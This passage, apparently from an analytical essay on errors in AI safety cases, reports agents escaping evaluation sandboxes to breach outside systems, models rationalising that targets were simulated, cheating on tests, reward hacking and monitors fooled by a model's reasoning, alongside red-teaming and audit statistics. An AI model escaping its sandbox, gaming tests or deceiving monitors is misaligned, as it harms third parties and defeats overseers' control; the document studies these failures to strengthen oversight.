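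OpenAI had some evidence for it. The company ran the agents in sandboxes, disabled internet access for tasks that did not need it, and said it had "tested and validated this sandbox". But the agents found previously unknown flaws that those checks had missed.

By July, OpenAI also had evidence against the premise. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet when they were not supposed to. Axios reports that on 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity by agents, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, a service the agents had been misusing failed. The security team rebuilt it and evaluations resumed, but the leaders responsible did not know what the other team had seen in May. Within days the agents had internet access again. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect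 the activity to its own models until 20 July.

In safety-case terms, the observation in May was a defeater, but it did not reach anyone who was relying on the premise. OpenAI might have reacted in time if it had written down "these agents cannot reach the internet" as a condition for running the tests and named someone to stop the tests when the condition failed.

Monitoring would also have helped. OpenAI already had programs that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the version of these programs it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

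OpenAI has changed both the isolation and the monitoring. It now aims to design its networks so that an agent cannot reach the internet by breaking a single component, and it continuously uses its own models to attack the barriers. It requires monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, can use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it covers. The new measures did not prevent another escape from the network barrier on 20 September.

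Anthropic had weaker evidence for the same premise. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. Anthropic believed they had no internet connection and told its models so, but the machines were connected. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which models had gained access to real organisations' systems. In the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company's database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

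The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a follow-up letter that the earliest of these incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for longer. It was in a set of runs with internet access that the first search had missed. That search had relied on the company's belief about which runs could have been connected to the internet, and that belief was also wrong. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

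Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now wants its own staff and outside testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation. It also wants them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that each exercise has a solution, and monitor runs as they happen. Anthropic says instructions to the model should set a rule ("You should not access the internet") rather than make a claim about the environment that may be untrue.

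The two companies needed different checks. Someone who tried to reach the internet from one of Anthropic's test machines would probably have discovered the error in minutes. The same check would not have predicted OpenAI's failure, because OpenAI's environment had no open connection until the agents made one. OpenAI's premise was true only as long as the agents could not find a way out. The company was therefore relying on an inability claim about the agents' cyber skills while running tests to measure those skills.

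Anthropic also had to correct its first account of its own incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had kept writing that everything around them was simulated. When Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. If it had kept the first explanation, it might have fixed the environment and done little about the models.

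This finding also affects how much protection extra layers provide because, like Ord and colleagues' independent arguments, they help most when nothing makes them fail together. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's insistent claim that it was in a simulation.

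## What does a calculation error in an AI safety argument look like?

A developer can rely on sound principles, describe its system and users accurately, and still work out the wrong number. The mistake may be in the arithmetic or statistics, in the program that marks a test, or in the answers the program treats as correct. Competent people can usually settle whether there is such a mistake by checking the records, but they can rarely settle a dispute about how much stealth a dangerous AI would need that way. The organisations that found the mistakes described here did not classify them by Ord and colleagues' definitions, so the classification is again an interpretation.

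### No failures in 300 trials

The most common statistical inference in a safety case is probably that a system has a low failure rate because it had no failures in a test. Suppose a developer sends its chatbot 300 dangerous requests to find out how often it gives dangerous instructions. The chatbot refuses them all, and the developer writes in its safety case that the failure rate is 0%.

That is a calculation error. If the chatbot has a chance p of failing on each request, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

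(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation. At a failure rate of 1%, 10,000 uses would produce about 100 failures, so the developer cannot use this test to rule out that many.

Like Kent's collider figures, the 1% is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. But even a much lower rate can matter. Suppose the chatbot fails on average once in 10,000 requests. It would pass the 300-request test 97% of the time, yet over 10,000 requests it would have a 63% chance of failing at least once. To bring the upper bound down to 1 in 10,000, the developer would need to test about 30,000 requests without a failure.

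All this assumes that the trials are independent. Perhaps the developer wrote only 30 requests and tested ten wordings of each. If the chatbot always treats the ten wordings alike, the test contains 30 independent results, not 300, and the bound becomes

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095, or nearly 10%.

The developer could then face about 950 failures in 10,000 uses. The truth is usually somewhere between these extremes. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 trials count as about 55 independent ones, and the bound is about 5%. A test with no failures gives no information about ρ, because all the results are the same, so the developer has to estimate ρ from other tests or assume the worst case, ρ = 1.

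A second analyst can correct for the repeated wordings if the log records which request each trial came from, but she cannot tell from it whether real users will make requests unlike any of the 30. If they do, the developer has also made a modelling error, which no statistical correction will remove.

### A mistake in METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has to account for similar test items when it calculates its best-known statistic, a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. A developer might cite a short time horizon in an inability argument, as evidence that a model cannot carry out a long project by itself. METR's test suite has about 230 tasks in only about 80 families of similar tasks, so METR gives each task in a large family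 less weight. To calculate its margin of error, it resamples whole families first, then tasks, then attempts.

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) explained the calculation and a mistake that it had corrected on 3 March. For each AI model, METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. METR's program should simply have chosen the h and β that made the observed results most likely, but it also subtracted a penalty of β², which favoured flatter curves.

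The penalty made the 50% horizon too long for strong models. A strong model succeeds at most tasks in the suite, so its curve falls to 50% near the longest tasks, where there is little data to constrain it. The penalty flattened the curve, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. For weak models, the penalty tended to make the 50% horizon too short. It generally made the 80% horizon (the task length at which METR predicts an 80% success rate) too short for all models.

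After the correction, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. The forum user tdko noted at the time that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest model on this measure, fell from 14.5 hours to 12. METR gives the corrected figure as 11 hours 59 minutes.

METR calls this a modelling mistake, but by "model" it means the statistical curve. By Ord and colleagues' definitions it looks like a calculation error, because fitting the intended curve to the same data removes it, without new information about AI systems or the tasks. If METR had added the penalty on purpose, it would have been a modelling choice, and critics would have had to argue about its merits.

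Several choices on which analysts can reasonably differ have larger effects than the mistake did. METR tried many of them in the same note. It had also seen the effect of changing the tasks when it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January (METR, 2026).

| Change | Effect on 50% time horizons | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the penalty | Recent models down by up to 20% | Correction of a calculation error |
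| Fitting another reasonable curve | Recent models down by up to 35% | Modelling choice |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | Opus 4.6 down 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes; most models within 5–10% | Modelling choice |
| Allowing for errors in the estimated task lengths | Opus 4.6 down by perhaps 25–40% | Modelling choice |
| Enlarging the task suite | GPT-5 up 55%; two versions of GPT-4 down 35% and 57% | Modelling choice |

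In one of METR's experiments, counting Opus 4.6 as successful on every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved its record. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, and removing them made it fall more steeply. If a developer's safety case required a horizon below ten hours, Opus 4.6 would fail that requirement on its real results but meet it on the improved ones.

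METR points out that most of these alternatives stay within its published confidence intervals, which are very wide. It considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 times are estimates.

### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) obtained three very different time horizons from the same runs. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to score better without solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it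 extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Under its standard rule, METR counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If METR counts them as successes, the horizon is more than 270 hours. If it discards them, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement, and it warns on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that all figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

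The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, but that doesn't mean METR made an arithmetical mistake. The three figures depend on different judgements about what cheating shows. Counting it as failure gives the model no credit for a task it might have been able to solve honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for software skills the model may not have. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids both problems, but it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide.

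The right rule for scoring cheating depends on the threat model. A developer that wants to know whether a model can do weeks of honest research should not count stolen answers as successes. But if the worry is that the model will break out of its test environment, finding hidden source code is itself a worrying success. Choosing the wrong rule for the threat would be a modelling error, but a developer could also make a calculation error when applying any of the rules. For example, if reviewers miss a cheating attempt, the standard calculation counts it as a success. METR therefore uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people review the runs before it settles the scores.

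METR based its safety conclusion, that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, rather than on these three numbers. The strength of that conclusion therefore depends partly on whether OpenAI calculated those other scores correctly.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

A benchmark is a standard set of test problems for comparing AI models. The benchmarks discussed here measure capability, so their faults affect a safety argument only if it cites the scores. Developers do use such scores in safety decisions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tracking progress in autonomous software engineering as an important part of the company's *Preparedness Framework*.

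SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and a program then runs hidden tests on the result. OpenAI had already tried to remove bad problems in 2024, when three experts reviewed each candidate. For the new audit, it took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs and had at least six experienced software engineers examine each one. Another team rechecked any flaws the engineers reported.

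They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, although the problem description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used a different name would have failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

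The 59.4% share applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it had selected because a model often failed them. That is still 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%, and the best reported score at the time was 80.9%. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored 85%, faulty tests could have kept even a model that programmed perfectly below that threshold.

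Some models did pass tests that were almost impossible to pass without prior knowledge of the problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks, and OpenAI found evidence that models had learned about the problems from their training data. All the frontier models it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for certain problems. This contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, whereas overly strict tests have the opposite effect. An analyst can correct for overly strict tests by marking the old solutions again with a correct set of tests. Contamination is closer to a modelling error, because she cannot work out from those solutions how well the model would have done on problems it had never seen.

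OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then found that it had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated search that flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task in a separate check, which put the number of broken tasks at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

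The best models had scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. Even on the lower count of broken tasks, a model could not score that high by solving only the sound ones, so some of the passes must have come from broken tasks. One possible reason is that some tests checked too little and accepted incomplete solutions. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. An audit that begins with a model's failures, as the one of SWE-bench Verified did, is well suited to finding tests that reject correct work but would tend to miss tests that accept bad work.

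Answers to mathematics benchmarks are easier to state, but not necessarily easier to get right. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems written and checked by expert mathematicians. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before it published new scores. A month later, it released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 in the set, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

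Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's scores rose after the correction, but the ranking of the models stayed similar. The errors therefore mattered little to someone who wanted to know which model was best at mathematics. They would have mattered more to a developer trying to show that its model was below a fixed level, because they made every model look weaker. Developers usually make this kind of claim in safety arguments about capability thresholds.

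These error rates are far higher than the one mistake in a thousand that Ord and colleagues guessed for simple calculations. Writing a hard problem with a complete description and a fair test takes expert judgement, and expert reviewers had already missed many of the faults.

### Bugs in scoring and training software

Even with good problems, the marking program can measure the wrong thing. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a task in which the model had to make a training program run faster. The model found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved all the relevant work into it. The timed part then did almost nothing, so the program appeared to run much faster. Timing the whole program would remove this false gain. In a second task, the model found the data that the marking program used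 to check its forecasts and trained its forecasting system on them. The evaluator would have to run that task again, because marking the same forecasting system again would not measure how well it forecasts unseen data.

Bugs can also change the AI system itself. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview discloses errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic did not think these errors posed significant safety risks for this model, but admitted the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. It also said its checks had not caught every faulty training environment before training began.

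According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported in the same document that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, and the reward function is the program that scores the model's work during reinforcement learning. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A model rewarded partly for its written reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good even when it goes on to misbehave, which would make monitors that read the reasoning less reliable.

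If a developer's safety case said that the developer had never trained on the chain of thought, this bug would have made that premise false. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, points out that Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview relied little on the chain of thought, so the error did not undermine a main part of the case. Although a software bug caused it, this is a modelling error rather than a calculation error, because Anthropic had to correct its description of how it had trained the model. Recalculating the model's test scores would not fix the problem.

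Redwood Research thinks that an audit of 100 randomly chosen inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the bug. The arithmetic supports this. With 8% of inputs affected, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains at least one is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9998.

The auditor must also know that the chain of thought should not be there. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same audit would have had at most about a 1% chance of including one. For rarer faults, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test in which the developer changes only the chain of thought in a sample of training records and checks whether the reward changes.

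### What another analyst needs

Independent recomputation works best on calculation errors because the second analyst need not agree with the developer about anything else. A critic may think that time horizons are a poor measure of danger, but if she fits the same curve to the same data, she should get the same horizon as the developer. If their figures differ, at least one of them has made a mistake, and they can compare their steps until they find it. But if the developer has described the system wrongly, she will copy the wrong description along with the data and get the same wrong answer. Recalculation could not have revealed, for example, that Anthropic's red team had tested one key component of a monitoring system and not the full system, which Anthropic clarified three days after publishing its risk update for Mythos Preview.

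She should also write her own program, because rerunning the developer's code will repeat its bugs. METR's penalty term, for example, would have produced the same inflated horizons no matter how many people ran the program.

For outsiders to do this work, a developer has to publish more than a score and a margin of error:

- the result of every trial, including crashed and discarded runs, with a label for the prompt or family it came from
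- the rules for marking success, failure and cheating, and a list of the runs that reviewers marked again
- the marking program, the answer key and the code for the statistical analysis.

With the labels, an outsider can notice that 300 trials came from 30 prompts. With the marking rules and the list of re-marked runs, they can calculate a time horizon for each way of treating cheating. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, and outsiders have used them. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits several growth trends to METR's results, including one that eventually levels off. The original analysis left out a trend with a break around the time of OpenAI's o1 because the public repository did not go back far enough. An appendix added later uses the full data.

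If a developer publishes the problems and answers, future models may learn them in training, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private for this reason. A developer can still publish the result for each task without its text, which lets outsiders check the statistics but not the answer key. OpenAI's engineers needed the problem descriptions, the tests and the reference solutions to find the faults they did. For private tasks, a developer would have to give a few outside experts confidential access to all three.

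Confidentiality can limit what those experts tell the public. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

Some safety arguments contain no final calculation to check. Anthropic judges the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", and gives no number. An outsider with all the data could recalculate the test results that support this judgement, but if she found a mistake, she could not work out how much it should change the conclusion.

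## Which errors can red-teaming the system find?

Red-teaming is good at finding modelling errors. A safety case describes a system and its surroundings, and a red team tests that description by trying to break the real system. If a developer claims that no user can get past a chatbot's safeguards, one successful attack refutes the claim, however much evidence supported it. Claims about effort are harder to refute. If a developer claims that a novice needs 100 hours on average to get past the safeguards, an attacker who does it in 20 casts doubt on the figure but does not disprove it.

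A red team will miss even a modelling error if it uses the wrong kind of attack. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warned in November 2026 that a model may refuse an inappropriate request at first and then provide the information after several follow-up questions. A red team that sends only single requests will never see this happen, however many it sends.

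Theory errors are much harder to find by red-teaming, because a red team uses the theory to choose its targets and to decide what counts as success. DeepMind claims, for example, that severe harm requires top human-level stealth. A red team could try to get Gemini 2.5 Pro to act more stealthily than it had in DeepMind's tests. Success would show that DeepMind had underestimated the model, and failure would be more evidence that the model lacks the ability, but neither would show whether severe harm requires that much stealth. A team told to cause the worst simulated incident it could, by any means, might do better. If it caused a severe incident with a model that had shown no stealth, it would have a counterexample to DeepMind's claim.

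Red teams also leave most of the arithmetic unchecked. An attack may expose a wrong success rate by accident. In the invented cyberattack case, where the marking program counted crashed runs as failures, a red team that succeeded in 4% of its attempts would give the developer a reason to question the 1% rate in the safety case. But no attack on the system would reveal that someone had typed 20 groups of attackers instead of 200. Finding that mistake requires people to look for flaws in the written argument.

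### What a failed attack shows

When a red team finds nothing, the safeguards may have no flaw, or the team may have missed it. Let p be the chance, before the test, that there is a flaw. Let d be the detection rate, the probability that the team finds a flaw if there is one. The chance that there is no flaw is 1 − p, and the chance that there is one and the team misses it is p(1 − d). Together these make 1 − pd, the total chance that the team finds nothing. Once it has found nothing, the chance that a flaw remains is therefore

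p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose a developer starts with a 30% chance of a flaw and its red team finds 70% of flaws. Then

(0.3 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.09 / 0.79 ≈ 0.11.

The failed attacks have reduced the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 11%. A developer that wrote "red-teaming found no flaw" in its safety case and treated the matter as settled would be ignoring that remaining 11%.

The answer depends heavily on d, which developers rarely know and have an incentive to overstate.

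| Detection rate | Chance that a flaw remains, starting from 30% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 29% |
| 70% | 11% | 55% |
| 50% | 18% | 67% |
| 35% | 22% | 72% |
| 10% | 28% | 78% |

If the developer believes that d is 70% when it is really 35%, it will report an 11% chance of a remaining flaw when the right figure is 22%. At a detection rate of 10%, the developer learns almost nothing from the exercise. The right-hand column matters for new and complicated systems, which are likely to have a flaw from the start. For these systems, even after a good red team finds nothing, the chance of a remaining flaw is between a quarter and a half.

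A second red team helps only if it can find flaws that the first team misses. If each team has a 70% detection rate and they miss flaws independently, the chance that both miss a given flaw is 9%. If neither finds a flaw, the chance that one remains then falls from 11% to about 4%. But perhaps any competent team would find the same 70% of flaws and no team would find the other 30%. In that case the second team adds nothing, and the chance of a remaining flaw stays at 11%. Teams with the same training, tools and instructions are probably closer to this case than to independence.

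The detection rate also differs between kinds of error, which limits how much red-teaming can do for the argument as a whole. The reader of the invented cyberattack case put the chance that its argument was sound at 84.6%, after giving the theory 95% and the model 90%. Suppose a red team that finds 70% of modelling errors, and no errors of the other kinds, now reports that it has found nothing. The chance of a modelling error under an adequate theory was 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, so the chance that the argument is sound rises to

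0.846 / (1 − 0.095 × 0.7) ≈ 0.907.

Her estimate of the risk falls from about 1 in 620 to about 1 in 980. More than half of the remaining chance of an unsound argument comes from the theory. If the team found every modelling error, her estimate would still be about 1 in 1,350, more than seven times the 1 in 10,000 that the developer stated.

### How well do auditors find planted faults?

Measuring a detection rate requires checking how many known faults the testers find. The company in the coding-agent example did this by planting damaging changes in its engineers' review work. Blind audits apply the same idea to an AI model. One group trains the model to have a hidden fault, and another tries to identify the fault without being told what it is.

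Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for such audits in *AuditBench*, whereas earlier work had supplied only a handful. They gave each model one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each model, wrote down ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if another AI model judged any of them right. It did this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

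The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary chat alone, and in 58% with the best tool, which uses another AI model to generate many varied prompts. If these were detection rates for a safety test, finding nothing would reduce a 30% chance of a fault to 22% with chat alone and 15% with the tool.

Results varied widely around these averages. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of audits of models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. The tool's benefit largely disappeared on models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training. A developer that tested its red team only on the easier models would greatly overestimate the team's success on the harder ones, and nobody knows which kind a naturally misaligned model would resemble.

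The type of fault matters as much. Using chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits but excessive deference to users in only 17. When Sheshadri and colleagues also gave it summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had held with each model, it found the deference in 41 audits but the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so it tended to produce evidence about some faults and distract the agent from others. This is a small example of the threat-model problem, because auditors find more of the faults their scenarios cover.

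Some tools produced accurate evidence when the researchers tested them separately but did not help the agent. The agent sometimes hardly used the tool, sometimes could not tell useful output from noise, and sometimes had the evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. One tool, meant to make models more honest by changing their internal activity, reduced the success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Developers may therefore claim too much in a safety case if they treat a tool's accuracy in isolation as the detection rate of the people or agents who use it.

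These success rates cannot go straight into the formula. The agent knew that each of the 56 models had a planted behaviour and always gave ten guesses, whereas a real auditor has to decide whether there is anything to find. Without fault-free models, the tests also could not measure the rate of false alarms. However, the agent was a small model that stopped after writing 25,000 tokens (fragments of words), and a stronger auditor with several weeks might do much better. The results are better evidence that detection rates vary widely, and that a rate measured on one kind of fault is a poor guide to the rate for another.

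A developer with no planted faults can roughly estimate how many flaws remain unfound by comparing two teams' results. Suppose one team finds ten flaws in a sandbox and another finds eight, four of which the first team also found. The second team found four of the first team's ten, which suggests it detects about 40% of flaws. If its eight flaws are 40% of the total, there are about 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain. The real number is probably higher, because flaws that are easy for one team to find tend to be easy for the other, and the resulting overlap makes both teams' detection rates look higher than they are.

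### From red-team hours to expected harm

Almost every safeguard on a public chatbot will fail against someone with enough time, so it is more useful for a developer to measure how long that takes than to ask only whether a red team found a flaw. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written with members of the UK AI Security Institute, shows how to use that time to estimate harm.

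The imaginary developer has an assistant that could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer cannot argue that the assistant is unable to give this help, so it relies on safeguards: training the assistant to refuse, classifiers that check requests and answers, identity checks, account bans and daily fixes for newly discovered weaknesses. It wants to show that, with these safeguards, the assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm.

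Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the path to a given harm. Red-team members then try to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how long each member takes. Constant bans would interrupt this work, so the developer lets members carry on, tells them when they would have been banned, and adds the time a separate team needed to get round a ban. The resulting curve, E(r), gives the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards.

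The developer already has an estimate of a novice's chance of success after a given time with the unprotected assistant. Write p_pre for this curve, p_post for the same curve with safeguards, and Q for the number of requests a novice uses per day. Then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Because the novice spends time on the safeguards, they reach the same chance of success later than before. The developer calculates the expected harm per year by multiplying the number of attempts by the harm from a successful attempt and by the average chance of success, given how long novices are willing to keep trying. The developer then subtracts the harm that would have occurred without the assistant to get the harm that the assistant adds.

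In a simplified example with invented numbers, novices make ten attempts a year. With the unprotected assistant, a novice needs ten weeks to reach a 5% chance of success, and 40% of them would persist that long, so the developer expects 10 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.2 successful attacks a year. The red team finds that the safeguards add 15 weeks. Only 4% of novices would persist for 25 weeks, so the expected number falls to 10 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.02. If novices would carry out 0.01 successful attacks a year without any assistant, the assistant adds 0.01 a year.

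Red-teaming supplied only the 15 weeks. The other inputs come from elsewhere:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red-teaming, with expert adjustment for bans |
| Success with the unprotected assistant, and requests used per day | Experts, using tests of the assistant's capabilities |
| Success with no assistant | Experts |
| Number of attempts, and how long novices persist | Experts |
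| Harm from a successful attempt | Experts |

If the experts are wrong about persistence and 12% of novices would keep going for 25 weeks, the expected number of attacks is 0.06 and the assistant adds 0.05, five times the stated figure. The red team could work for another year without discovering the error, because its members are paid professionals and how long they persist doesn't show when a discouraged amateur would give up.

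Clymer and colleagues set careful conditions for the one input that red-teaming supplies. They want the red team's members to be more skilled than the novices, to earn bonuses for success and to own no shares in the developer, since a shareholder might prefer the assistant to pass. The members may attempt the easiest requests first and use anything a novice could buy, including on black markets. These conditions make the team more likely to overstate the danger than to understate it. However, the team cannot correct an unrepresentative set of requests, because it attempts only the requests the experts wrote.

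The calculation also rests on six assumptions. The paper admits that some are false but maintains that a developer can make all of them cautious. One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. This is the closest the case comes to a general theory, and it could contain a theory error. If an assistant also gave novices the confidence to try, or kept them going when they would otherwise have given up, the estimate would miss that harm. Red-team members measure time, so their results would be the same whether or not the assistant had these effects.

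The printed formula for the risk with no assistant appears to contain a misprint. It uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, where the definitions call for the curve with no assistant. This seems harmless in a paper that makes no claim about a real system. But a developer that programmed the formula as printed would subtract 0.2 instead of 0.01 in the example above and conclude that releasing the assistant prevents attacks, and red-teaming could not expose the mistake.

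The developer keeps red-teaming after release, because a new technique could suddenly make the safeguards useless, and promises to respond within a month. In a simulation with example values, risk took three months to pass the limit after the safeguards failed completely, so a month was soon enough. That margin again depends mostly on the experts' estimates, and Clymer and colleagues say that this kind of safety case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or a few days. They describe the whole calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It is still better than only reporting that a red team spent 1,000 hours, because the developer has to explain why 1,000 hours should be enough.

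### OpenAI's red-teaming and the September gap

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a rare example of what happens after a developer red-teams a real safety premise. On 18 August, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it hardened and red-teamed its research environments. Some work stayed on hold until staff could move it to the more secure set-up.

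On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the internet anyway. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, because a configuration gap let the agent send questions to a public chatbot. This is a modelling error in Ord and colleagues' terms, which OpenAI does not use, because OpenAI had again wrongly assumed that the environment was isolated.

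The second assumption held. The monitoring system flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. The argument also needed the premise that an alert leads promptly to a stop, and that premise failed.

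Either the August red team missed the gap, or someone introduced it later and made the August result out of date, in which case even a perfect red team would not have found it. A higher detection rate would help with missed gaps, and testing again after every change would help with new ones. OpenAI's guidelines of late September cover both. The Indian Express reports that they call for repeated red-teaming with saved copies of the models in training, and for attacks on every service that a model could touch.

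Ordinary training also has an advantage over a red team because it involves far more runs. The September agent was not told to attack anything. Its task was to identify a person from clues in a blog post, and it began testing the network when its search tool returned nothing useful. Suppose an agent stumbles on a certain gap once in 100,000 runs. A red team that makes 1,000 runs has about a 1% chance of finding it, while a training programme with a million runs is almost certain to. A skilled attacker who looks for gaps on purpose will do much better per run, but would need a success rate about 1,000 times higher to match the training programme.

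In its next, more demanding campaign, OpenAI set teams of agents, based on its models with the strongest cyber abilities, to attack isolated copies of its own infrastructure. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), OpenAI gave the agents code, configuration details, and goals such as reaching an outside server or crossing an internal security boundary. This access should raise the detection rate, since the agents don't have to learn how the system works before looking for its weaknesses.

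After July, OpenAI had cut most connections to the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these remaining services. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes one in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web relies on, so the flaw affected far more than OpenAI's own systems.

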